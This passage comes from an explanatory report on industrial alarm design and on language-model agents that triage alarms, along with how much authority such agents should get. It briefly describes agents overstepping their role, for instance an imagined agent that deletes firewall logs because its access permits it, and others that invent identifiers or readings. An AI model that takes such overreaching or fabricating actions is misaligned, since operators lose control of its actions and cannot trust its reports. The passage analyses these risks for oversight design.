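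The best response to false alarms also depends on whether they come from the same machines each time. If the fleet's 2% daily false-alarm rate applies to each healthy machine independently, about 45% of them will raise at least one false alarm in a month. If badly fitted sensors cause the false alarms, the same 200 machines may raise them every day, and refitting the sensors would help more than changing the limit.

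Agents built on language models can have the same problem. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its monitoring agent with threshold alarms because the agent also diagnoses causes. But the diagnosis starts only when performance moves more than two standard deviations from its baseline, which is itself a threshold. When performance crosses it, another agent first tries adjusting the machine's controller, so a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary adjustment. Each change must pass a simulation test before the system applies it.

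### Adding up small deviations

A limit on single readings can miss a series of slightly high ones, even though together they may be strong evidence of a fault. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up. It measures each reading in standard deviations above normal, subtracts an allowance (often 0.5), and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.5, readings of 1.2, 0.3 and 1.9 would take the total from zero to 0.7, then 0.5, then 1.9. The agent raises an alarm when the total passes a chosen limit. A second total does the same for low readings.

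With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of about 4.8, a CUSUM test gives one false alarm every 370 readings, the same as a three-standard-deviation limit on single readings. If a fault raises the average by one standard deviation, the CUSUM total grows by about 0.5 per reading and passes its limit after about ten readings. The single-reading limit would take 44 on average. This is why JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift.

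The test can be slower to catch a sudden large fault. A jump of four standard deviations adds only 3.5 to the total, so an alarm may need a second reading. Engineers can run an ordinary limit alongside the test to catch such jumps immediately. A legitimate change, such as a heavier load, also adds to the total unless the agent adjusts for it. The false-alarm rate also depends on how the readings are distributed. In a simulation with skewed readings, SigmaXL found a false alarm about every 161 readings instead of every 370.

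### Requiring sensors to agree

Suppose each machine in the fleet has two sensors with independent errors, each with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the agent raises an alarm only when both sensors indicate a fault, there are about four false alarms instead of 200. Precision rises to 69%, but the detection rate falls to about 90%. With three sensors and an alarm whenever at least two indicate a fault, the detection rate is above 99% and there are about 12 false alarms. Both figures are better than with a single sensor, but each machine needs two more sensors.

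These gains shrink quickly if the sensors share a cause of error. If hot weather triggers both sensors on 1% of healthy machines, requiring both to agree produces about 100 false alarms, and precision falls to 8%. Different kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together, and Plevris recommends combining images with other data partly for this reason.

If an alarm requires every sensor to agree, one broken sensor can block a true alarm. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a level indicator showed the liquid in a tower falling back towards normal while the tower was flooding to a height of 120 feet or more. Several alarms also failed to sound, according to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*. An agent should therefore report any disagreement between sensors as a possible sensor fault, even if it doesn't raise the main alarm.

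### Limits that adapt to recent data

A fixed limit can become outdated when an asset's normal behaviour changes, for example with the seasons. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts to recent data. A general-purpose forecasting model predicts the next reading, and the method compares the prediction error with past errors. In the basic version, if one of 99 past errors is at least as large as the new one, the score is (1 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 2%. An operator who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate sets the alarm for scores below 5%.

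This rate is guaranteed only if the order of the errors does not matter, but it often does for readings taken over time. Martinez Gil and colleagues therefore weight past errors differently and keep adjusting the weights so that the scores match the actual frequency of errors. The guarantee loosens as the weighted past errors differ more from current conditions.

In tests on seven datasets with the forecasting model Chronos, their method had an average false-alarm rate of 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for a version that did not adapt. On the fleet of 10,000 machines, 7.7% would mean about 770 false alarms per check. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers chose each threshold afterwards to get the best detection score, and a company looking for rare faults would choose a stricter one. At the same conference, Zhu et al. (2026) concluded in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners* that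 current ways of using such general-purpose models to find anomalies are insufficient.

The main danger is that the method may adapt to the fault. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that it detects the start of an abnormal period and then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which they count as an advantage because it reduces repeated alarms. But if nobody responds to the first alarm, there may not be another, and a slow fault might never raise an alarm at all. If the chiller's efficiency fell steadily from 6.0 to 5.0 over a month, it would drop by less than 0.25 in any week, which might stay within a limit based on the previous week. Axelsson describes how an attacker could exploit this kind of adaptation deliberately, by gradually training a detector to accept illegitimate activity.

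A simple safeguard is to also keep a fixed limit, such as the earlier alarm at an efficiency of 5.5. The agent can also keep an alarm active until someone has found the cause, even if new readings start to look normal compared with recent ones.

### Grouping alarms and stopping repeats

Even true alarms can overwhelm people when one fault sets off many of them. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after they released flammable liquid from an overfilled drum. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a control desk normally staffed by one person had received 3,712 alarms in the preceding 12 hours. When the drum's high-level alarm sounded, an operator took seven minutes to radio the workers outside, and 55 alarms arrived in that time.

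Six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 that sounded between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. The most frequent, which sounded 22 times in one minute, indicated high flow into the drum from another part of the refinery. Silencing it would have removed information that could have helped the operators find the source of the liquid, although the CSB found no evidence that anyone acted on the alarm.

The CSB recommends methods that stop an alarm from repeating without removing it. A deadband requires a reading to move some distance back inside its limit before the alarm clears. For example, a tank alarm that starts at 80% full might clear only below 75%, so that small waves around 80% can't set it off repeatedly. The drawback is that the alarm stays active after the reading has returned inside the limit. A delay makes the alarm wait until the reading has been outside the limit for a set time, which leaves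 less time to respond to a real fault.

Grouping shows the operator one alarm for several related signals. After a compressor stops, for example, low pressure and low flow downstream are expected, so one message about the compressor can replace dozens. But the group can hide a second, unrelated fault, such as a leak that also causes low pressure. The refinery's new policy allows this kind of suppression only when the hidden alarms aren't useful and hiding them can't create a hazard. An agent that groups alarms should keep the individual signals available for anyone who investigates.

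Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. During the Toledo emergency, an operator shelved two high-level alarms on a tower as it filled with the liquid that later overflowed into the drum. The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the alarms more manageable and that the operators could then have stopped the flow. That conclusion is hypothetical. The CSB also found that the refinery lacked adequate safeguards against overfilling the drum.

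### Alarm-rate targets in industrial standards

Two documents guide much of the process industry on alarms: ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that own and operate industrial equipment. The table gives their main targets for one operator's console, from IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). The figures come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA has since published a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

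| Measure | ISA-18.2 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in normal operation | About 1 per 10 minutes | About 1 per 10 minutes |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | No figure listed |
| Alarms left active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 | Under 10 |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | About 80%, 15% and 5% |

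An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The EEMUA target for normal operation, an average of one alarm every ten minutes or 144 a day, leaves little room for false alarms. Two sensors with independent checks every minute and limits at two standard deviations would together produce about 131 false alarms a day. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles met the target.

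The standards also define an alarm more strictly than many monitoring systems do, since it must indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. This fits the cost rule, because a message that doesn't justify any action shouldn't interrupt anyone. ISA-18.2 suggests moving an alarm to another system if the operator would only pass the information on. The IChemE Safety Centre advises plants with poor figures to start with the few alarms that repeat most often, and to review the full list if that isn't enough.

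Monthly averages can hide a dangerous day. The CSB points out that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the flood target even if one operator spent nearly a whole shift in a flood. At Toledo, the desk's alarm rate peaked at 281 in ten minutes, while EEMUA 191 calls anything over 100 after a major upset "definitely excessive". The CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual floods. The society agreed and supplied a timetable, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The CSB reports that the refinery now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

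A plant can meet all of these targets and still miss faults, because raising every limit also reduces the number of alarms. If staff record what they find after each alarm, the plant can calculate precision but not the detection rate. To calculate the detection rate, it must also check whether an alarm came before each failure, early enough for someone to act. With only ten developing faults among 10,000 machines, collecting enough failures for a reliable estimate may take years.

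## How language-model agents investigate an alarm

When an alarm goes off, someone has to find out whether it is real, what caused it and who it affects. Engineers call this triage. It usually takes many small queries, and each result affects which query to run next, so a fixed script can handle only the simpler cases. Some companies now have language-model agents do the triage and give an engineer a written diagnosis.

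### From alarm to work order

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to look things up. It makes a tool call by writing the name of a function and the values to pass to it. For example, a call might request Chiller 9's condenser flow over the past week. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then makes another call or gives its answer.

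In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) describe an agent they built at IBM to answer questions about chiller maintenance. The agent works in a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model first writes out its reasoning, then writes a short Python program as its action. One program can fetch a chiller's work orders, filter them by date and count them. With a small IBM model, the agent completed 24 of 36 requests in one attempt, but only 12 when the researchers removed the reasoning step.

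An investigation normally starts with the asset's history, including earlier alarms, past repairs and recent changes. For software, recent changes are worth checking early, because Google's book on reliability engineering, quoted by Congdon, attributes about 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Maintenance records can be harder to use. The work orders for the 11 chillers that Zhou and Patel studied had jargon-filled free-text descriptions and no failure codes, so the researchers used a language model to help label them with a set of 137 codes. The sorted records show, for example, that Chiller 9's corrective repairs in 2017 clustered in summer, so another repair in July would be weaker evidence of a new problem than one in January.

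The agent then needs several possible explanations and a way to choose between them. Suppose it is investigating the chiller's low-efficiency alarm from the earlier example. All four of the possible causes would lower the calculated efficiency, so checking it again would not help. The flow of condenser water is more useful, because a clogged strainer would very likely reduce it and the other faults probably wouldn't. With invented figures, finding a low flow changes the probabilities like this:

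| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of low flow if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale in the condenser | 40% | 20% | 29% |
| Lost refrigerant | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| Clogged strainer | 20% | 90% | 64% |
| Faulty sensor | 15% | 5% | 3% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of all four products. A clogged strainer is now the most likely explanation, but there is still about a one in three chance that the cause is something else. The agent could next check the pressure drop across the strainer. If a high reading is 19 times as likely with a clogged strainer as without one, it would raise the probability of a clog to 97%. Language-model agents don't normally do this arithmetic, but it shows why the best queries have results that should differ most between the explanations.

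Finally, the agent writes its diagnosis or drafts a work order. A technician needs to know the asset, its location, the suspected fault and the urgency. Listing the explanations the agent rejected, and the reading that counted against each, also helps the technician decide where to look next if the strainer turns out to be clean.

### The Kiro team's investigation at 2:33 am

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes how a team working on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, uses an agent to investigate its alarms. The team runs the service that passes users' requests to AI models from several companies. Somarouthu is a developer on the team, and the agent runs on the command-line tool that Kiro's customers use, so the team is describing its own product.

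At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from one of the models were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session. The agent measured the problem, classified it, tested competing explanations and posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It narrowed the cause to either a software bug or capacity scaling, confirmed that customers were affected, and recommended what to do next. The engineer on call read the diagnosis, decided between escalating the problem and addressing the bug, and typed a one-sentence instruction.

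An investigation a week earlier shows more clearly what the agent can add. An alarm on another new model seemed to indicate a capacity shortage across the whole model. The agent checked each error against the record of where the service had sent that request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers, which the team calls cells. (Somarouthu writes that the other cells had no errors, so the remaining 3.5% may be errors that the agent could not match to a cell.) The agent then checked whether the cells had uneven quotas, which exposed a bug in another service. An engineer could have done the same work, but Somarouthu doubts that anyone would have done it across dozens of accounts on a weekend night.

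The agent gets much of its guidance from 107 procedures, which the team calls skills, each a text file that explains how to handle one situation. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and Somarouthu writes that putting every procedure in the initial instructions stops working at about the tenth. The agent therefore starts with an index and opens a full procedure only when it matches the ticket. If the procedures averaged 1,000 words, loading all of them would take 107,000 words, while an index with 20 words per procedure, plus one full procedure, would take about 3,100.

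The team also gives the agent a memory of earlier work. Facts it always needs stay loaded, and it can search an archive of hundreds of past investigations. When an engineer corrects the agent, the software stores the correction and includes it in every later session. After a new kind of incident, the agent drafts a new procedure or a change to an existing one, and engineers review the draft. One such change added a step for checking individual cells to the rate-limit procedure on the same night as the incident that prompted it.

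For difficult judgements, the software asks models from three providers the same question and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. Agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the models may share a mistaken assumption, just as hot weather can make two sensors fail together.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. About one call in 32 does something else, so the percentage alone doesn't limit the harm the agent could do. Giving the agent read-only access to the team's cloud accounts is a stronger protection. The team also chose which two investigations to publish, so although they show that an agent can quickly produce a useful diagnosis, they don't show how often it is wrong.

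### Choosing each step or planning them all

The software can coordinate an investigation in two main ways. A supervisor chooses one step, reads the result and then chooses the next. A planner writes out all the steps at the start, and the software carries them out in order, running independent steps at the same time where possible.

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) reports results for both designs on AssetOpsBench, the test for maintenance agents that uses real chiller records. With both using GPT-4.1, the supervisor completed about 65% of the tasks and the planner about 38%. One likely reason is that the planner can't adjust its plan to what the early steps reveal. If each of five planned steps has a 90% chance of still being right when its turn comes, the whole plan is right only 59% of the time. A supervisor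 that discovers low condenser flow can check the strainer next. However, this compares two designs on one benchmark, and a planner that could revise its plan might do better.

The characteristic failure of supervisors is getting stuck in a loop. Zhou and Patel saw their agents repeat the same faulty step until they hit the step limit. The researchers' software now detects such loops, has a second model review the failed attempt, and adds the reviewer's advice to the instructions for the next attempt. It also makes the model's output gradually more random, which can break the repetition. Allowing up to five attempts raised the number of requests the small model completed from 24 to 29 out of 36.

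A fixed plan is easier for a person to check before it runs, and its cost is more predictable. These advantages matter most for routine work, such as checking a service after each software update. Congdon's prototype, described earlier, combines a fixed monitoring plan with an agent that is free to investigate whatever the plan flags. The Kiro team's stored procedures are another compromise, suggesting steps but letting the agent choose its next query.

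A team at the software company LaunchDarkly divides the work between three agents with narrow jobs, which communicate through the ticketing system Jira. The team faced a steady stream of alerts and failed software releases, and wanted to stop the agents from "confidently doing the wrong thing". A narrow job gives each agent fewer chances to stray from its task, and the tickets record what one agent passed to the next. However, a mistake in the first ticket could mislead the agents that read it later.

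### Agents that each watch one component

The Claude agents mentioned earlier, which Anthropic's engineers call "superfans", don't wait for an alarm. Each has a Slack channel and watches a single component of Scion or Antique, the company's new systems for storing and reviewing code. One watches a cache, for example, and another the queue of changes waiting to be merged.

Engineers would want this help partly because of the amount of activity. Anthropic (2026) reports that its staff and agents merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Willison (2026) notes in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that a team of seven built the new storage system. Anthropic's automated tests alone check out code about 25 million times a day, and seven people could not watch all of this activity closely.

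The engineers' claim that these agents catch what ordinary alerts miss is an impression from a team using its own company's model, and their description includes no count of problems found or false alarms. False alarms are a particular risk for an agent that looks for anything unusual because, as with repeated sensor checks, the more charts it examines, the more will look strange by chance. If engineers recorded what they found after each report, they could see whether the agent filters out these coincidences.

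An agent that watches only one component may also miss the cause of a problem that affects several. If a network link slows down, the agent watching the cache might report slow reads while the one watching the merge queue reports delays. To prevent duplicate reports, the Kiro team's agents share a tracker that lets only one of them escalate a given incident, even if ten notice it at once. Finding the common cause is harder and requires an agent or an engineer who can see both components.

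### Knowledge graphs for asset data

Some agent failures that look like poor reasoning come from how an organisation stores its data. In AssetOpsBench, sensor records, failure modes and work orders are in separate files with different formats. An agent must open several files and match their contents itself to find out which sensors could detect an overheating compressor.

A knowledge graph stores each asset, sensor, failure mode and event as a point, and each relationship as a labelled link. One link might record that a temperature sensor monitors overheating. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru converted the AssetOpsBench data into a graph of 12,647 points, including 11 chillers, 110 sensors, 12 failure modes and 6,256 events. In their system, the language model writes a query in Cypher, a language for searching graphs, instead of reading the files and working out an answer itself. The database does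 the matching and counting, and the model puts the result into words.

With this arrangement, GPT-4 passed 114 of 139 tasks (82%), compared with 91 (65%) in the published results for the original files. Two newer models reached 83%. However, the published results used a different scoring method. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru applied the benchmark's own scoring rules, GPT-4.1 completed about 71% of the tasks with the graph, compared with 65% without it, a gain of about 6 percentage points rather than 17. Even this comparison used a different model as the judge.

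The graph may not account for all of the gain. The researchers improved their instructions to the model over three versions, which passed 55%, 78% and 83% of the same 139 tasks, so the final version may suit those tasks unusually well. They also did not test an ordinary relational database that the model could query in SQL. They built the graph with Samyama, their own company's database, which gives them an interest in the result. The general conclusion that a database should do the counting is easier to accept than the claim that it must be a graph database.

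A version with no language model passed 99% of the tasks, but it used answers and rules that the researchers had written for those types of question. In 53 of the 139 cases, the software didn't consult the graph. A graph can't make forecasts, and the language-model version passed only 8 of 20 tasks in one group, mostly because 12 needed forecasting or other numerical models.

Graphs can help an agent work out what else a fault will affect. The researchers added links showing which air handling units depend on which chillers, so a query can find everything a failed chiller cools. These links need the same upkeep as an equipment register, because a query that follows an outdated link will return the wrong units every time.

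### Common errors and how to catch them

The hardest error to notice is a plausible but wrong cause. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions that match equipment failures to sensor readings. It answered 87% correctly with two options but only 42% with five. Extra training on similar questions raised its overall accuracy from 55% to 88%. The trained model's accuracy fell to between 41% and 43% on reworded questions with altered options, which suggests that it had learned the form of the questions better than it had learned about the machines. Larger models should do better, but the test shows that a convincing alternative can mislead a model that seems to know the subject.

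The best check is to look for a reading that would prove the diagnosis wrong. An agent that diagnoses a clogged strainer should have to state what the pressure drop would be if the strainer were clean, then measure the actual drop. Another check is to give a fresh session the same evidence in a different order. If the two diagnoses differ, the evidence is probably too weak to support either one.

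Counting errors are easier to prevent. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that agents often failed when they had to count events across many documents or combine records from different sources. A database can count reliably, but a query can still count the wrong thing. Suppose an agent matches 1,000 errors to routing records, as the Kiro agent did. If 750 of the requests have one routing record, 200 have two because the service retried them, and 50 have none, the result has 1,150 rows. An agent that counts rows will report 1,150 errors, although the result includes only 950 of the original errors. The agent can detect the missing errors by comparing the number of distinct request IDs before and after the match, and the duplicates by comparing the number of distinct IDs in the result with the number of rows.

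Percentages also need a baseline. Two cells that produce 96.5% of the errors are suspicious if they handle 10% of the traffic, but not if they handle 96.5% of it.

Agents also invent parameters, such as the name of a function or the identifier of a machine. Some of these mistakes stop the program, as when Zhou and Patel's agents called functions that did not exist. A wrong identifier can be more dangerous. If an agent asks for failures of "Chiller-06" and the register lists that machine under another code, the database may return nothing, and the agent may conclude that the chiller has never failed. The software should check every identifier, date and unit before running a query, and return "no such asset" when there is no match. The agent also needs accurate documentation. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's first version, the automatic description of the graph contained the wrong field names,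 and the model passed only 30% of the questions about failure modes. Correcting the description raised this to 93%.

Invented readings need a different check. The Kiro agent links every claim it posts to the query behind it, so an engineer can open the query and see whether the number is there. Software could do this by rerunning each query and comparing the result with the figure in the diagnosis.

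A correct diagnosis can also go out of date before someone approves the repair. At LegalZoom, an online legal services company, software rereads the data before applying an approved change and rejects the change if the data no longer match what the proposal was based on.

An agent that saves a mistake to memory can repeat it. The Kiro team's system for saving lessons once accepted any pending text, whether or not it was a lesson. The team now checks that each entry has the required format and removes unsuitable ones every night. The format check catches stray text, but it would accept a false lesson in the correct format.

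Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, found errors in saved memory in a test by Dosu, a company that sells shared memory for agents. Across 107 coding sessions on one project, agents had discovered the same build requirement 59 times, so saving it could have avoided a lot of repeated work. But the saved pages from an earlier collection included incorrect file paths and a claim that its cited source did not support. Someone had to check the claim against the source to catch the second error.

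Saved diagnoses can also seem to confirm one another. If an agent attributes an alarm to a strainer without checking it, then finds and repeats that diagnosis in later sessions, the archive will soon contain several cases that all rest on one guess. Each entry should record whether a repair or test confirmed the cause, and the agent should treat unconfirmed entries only as suggestions. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru similarly label each fact in their graph that came from a language model, so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement or a maintenance record.

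## Deciding what the agent may do without approval

An agent with a convincing diagnosis still needs permission to act on it, and the right permission can differ between actions, even for the same agent and fault. For example, an agent might be allowed to start a standby chiller by itself, but need approval to stop the faulty one and have no access to the controls that keep refrigerant from leaking. Operators therefore do better to grant authority for each action than to label a whole agent "autonomous" or "supervised".

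### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions should cover everything the agent's access allows, which is often more than its job requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, gives an imaginary example. A company's agent installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. Someone outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. Because its access permits it, the agent deletes the logs, which a list containing only "install updates" would not have covered.

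The next step is to rate each action in four ways.

- **Reversibility** is how easily someone can undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and what undoing it costs in practice. A person's approval doesn't make a deletion any easier to undo. Some actions are only partly reversible: an operator can restart a pump in a minute, but the batch it was feeding may be ruined.
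- **Reach** is the number of assets the action can affect, including those that depend on the one it changes. Restarting one server has a short reach, while editing a settings file that 500 servers share has a long one.
- **Time available** is how long the fault will take to cause serious harm, compared with how long a person takes to answer. If a server hall overheats in 20 minutes and the duty engineer normally replies in ten, there is time to ask. The figure to use is the reply time at three in the morning.
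- **Quality of evidence** depends on how often the agent has been right about this kind of fault, how old its data are, and whether an independent reading agrees.

For the chiller with the clogged strainer, the ratings might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Time to ask | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a work order to clean the strainer | Yes, by cancelling it | One machine | Days | Low efficiency and low flow | Act |
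| Start the standby chiller | Yes, in minutes | One cooling loop | About 10 minutes | Low efficiency and low flow | Act, then report |
| Stop the faulty chiller | Yes, if it restarts | One server hall | Hours, once the standby is running | Pressure drop across the strainer | Ask |
| Drain a cooling tower | Only by refilling it over several hours | Every hall on the loop | Hours | Weather forecast and water temperature | Ask |
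| Switch off a safety interlock | Not if it injures someone first | Anyone nearby | Irrelevant | Never good enough | Forbidden |

Averaging the ratings would be a mistake, because strong evidence can't make up for an action being irreversible. It is safer to rule out any action that could disable a safety system, require approval for any that is irreversible or far-reaching, and weigh drawbacks only for the rest.

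Some actions that are harmless on their own become dangerous in combination. Stopping one of two chillers is a small, reversible step while the other is running, but stopping both leaves the hall without cooling. Permission should therefore depend on the current state. For example, the agent may stop a chiller only if the others can carry the whole load.

The agent shouldn't set these ratings itself, since the mistake that led it to propose a bad action could also lead it to classify that action as safe. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators decide which actions need approval.

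### Levels of automation

Engineers have been trying to describe the division of work between people and machines since long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale. It is still the best known:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
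| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

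Approval before action is Level 5, and supervision with a veto is Level 6.

A single level of automation can't fully describe a system that does several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. NVIDIA's leak policy has a low level of automation for analysis and a high one for action, while its diagnostic agents have the reverse.

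Parasuraman and colleagues would choose levels of automation mainly by how they affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency, and skills. They would then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Researchers dispute the evidence that a given level produces a given effect. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on these levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move away from artificial situations. The scales are safer to use for describing permissions than for predicting how well people and machines will work together.

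Some recent scales for AI agents also try to separate what an agent can do from what it may do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat the level as a design decision that doesn't have to follow from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has five levels of allowed autonomy. At the middle level, each action needs a person's approval, a way to return to the previous step, or some other means of limiting the damage. Ren and colleagues instead propose five levels of capability for industrial agents, from assisting with a tool to improving their own skills. At the third level, the agent is an expert in a task such as diagnosing complex equipment, but people generally still confirm safety-critical operations.

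*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) proposes four levels of assistance for agents that monitor the condition of machines, with the highest allowed only after field testing. It also ranks an analyst's tasks from easiest to hardest to automate: searching old fault reports, relating faults to particular components, detecting and classifying new faults, estimating how severe they are, and finally predicting a part's remaining life and recommending maintenance.

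Their own results support this caution. On data from a paper mill, their agent's assessment matched the analysts' notes in 92 of 130 cases (71%), counting 20 in which it was only partly right. Another language model graded the assessments. A human analyst who reviewed the first ten cases accepted at least one answer that the model had marked wrong, so the true figure could be somewhat different. An agent with this record could help an analyst sort alarms, but the operator should think carefully before letting it stop a machine.

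### When asking is worth the wait

Requiring approval prevents some wrong actions but also delays every correct one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that operators should set the level of autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. Operators can use the cost rule for alarms to decide whether an action is worth taking, and a similar calculation to decide whether the agent should ask first.

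Suppose an agent's diagnosis is right 90% of the time, a wrong action costs $100,000, and a reviewer catches 70% of wrong actions. The average saving from review is:

- 0.10 × 0.70 × $100,000 = $7,000

If getting an answer takes 15 minutes, the agent should ask when the wait costs $3,000 and act without asking when it costs $15,000. If a wrong action costs only $10,000, review saves $700 on average, which is less than either wait costs, so acting is better in both cases.

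| Cost of a wrong action | Average saving from review | If the wait costs $3,000 | If the wait costs $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $7,000 | Ask | Act |
| $10,000 | $700 | Act | Act |

The example assumes that reviewers never reject a correct action. If they reject 5% of correct actions, and each rejection costs $20,000 because the fault continues, the saving falls by 0.90 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $900, to $6,100. This doesn't change any of the decisions in the table. The 70% catch rate is also an assumption, and tired or hurried reviewers may catch far fewer errors. If a mistake costs $100,000 and waiting costs $3,000, review pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least 30% of wrong actions.

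The agent's accuracy matters just as much. If it were right only 71% of the time, review would save 0.29 × 0.70 × $100,000, or about $20,300, and the agent should ask for approval even when the wait costs $15,000. An agent may diagnose some faults much more accurately than others, so the operator should use its accuracy for the fault in question rather than an overall average.

If waiting costs $3,000 per 15 minutes, or $200 a minute, and review saves $7,000, asking is worthwhile for waits of up to 35 minutes. At night the engineer might take an hour. Even then, the agent shouldn't necessarily go ahead without approval, because it can often take a cheap, reversible action that gives the engineer time to respond. Suppose starting a standby chiller costs $500 and reduces the cost of waiting from $15,000 to $1,000. Asking then costs $1,500 in total, well below the $7,000 that review saves.

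The average cost of a wrong action can hide a rare disaster. Suppose 99 wrong actions in 100 cost $10,000 each, but one costs $9 million. The average is still about $100,000, so the calculation gives the same answers as before. But a company that could not survive losing $9 million needs a firm limit on the action, however much it costs to wait for approval. Actions that could injure someone also need a firm limit.

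People also cannot review every action. Spending one minute on each of T-Mobile's roughly 30,000 antenna adjustments during the January storm would have taken 500 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends defining the points at which people intervene according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing the requirements as the agent proves reliable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people approve requests mechanically if they get too many, but may get a request too late if there are too few. It describes the right balance as an unsolved research question.

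The wording of a request also affects whether review is useful. "Allow this action?" gives the engineer almost nothing to check. A useful request might read "Stop Chiller 2 and move 1,250 kilowatts to Chiller 3, which has 1,400 kilowatts free", with links to the readings. In a talk to reliability engineers, Papapanagiotou (2025) proposed that every change come with a preview of its effects, a reason and a link to the ticket before a person confirms it.

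### What security agencies advise

Government security agencies are more cautious than the cost calculation alone would suggest. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with help from eight other agencies from seven countries, including the United States. The guidance covers computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those in power stations and water works.

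It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can be unreliable and make up plausible information. It also advises operators to limit any AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and partly because some AI systems are too slow for equipment that needs a response within a strict time limit.

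CISA and its partners expect language models to work mostly on business networks, using data exported from the plant. They prefer that the plant send data out without giving the AI a permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the agent has no direct route to the machinery. They also want operators to decide in advance when poor AI performance should trigger a return to conventional automation or manual control.

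One of the guidance's examples is an imaginary system that is meant to detect generator failures 30 days in advance. Its main risk is that the company replaces equipment too early. A few hours of review would take up very little of those 30 days, so there is little reason to let such a system order a replacement by itself.

The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which covers language-model agents more generally, advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to expand their authority in stages. It recommends that actions such as resetting a system or deleting critical records need human approval, and that the system hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The agencies also want to stop agents from changing their own permissions.

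Organisations that strictly followed the rule about low-risk tasks would not need the procedure the agencies also recommend for high-stakes actions, in which several agents must agree and a person must then approve. That procedure can sensibly be read as a backstop for organisations that use agents for riskier tasks than the agencies would like. The recommendations also rest on the agencies' judgement and on imagined scenarios, so they are not evidence of how much each measure reduces accidents.

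### Technical limits on the agent's actions

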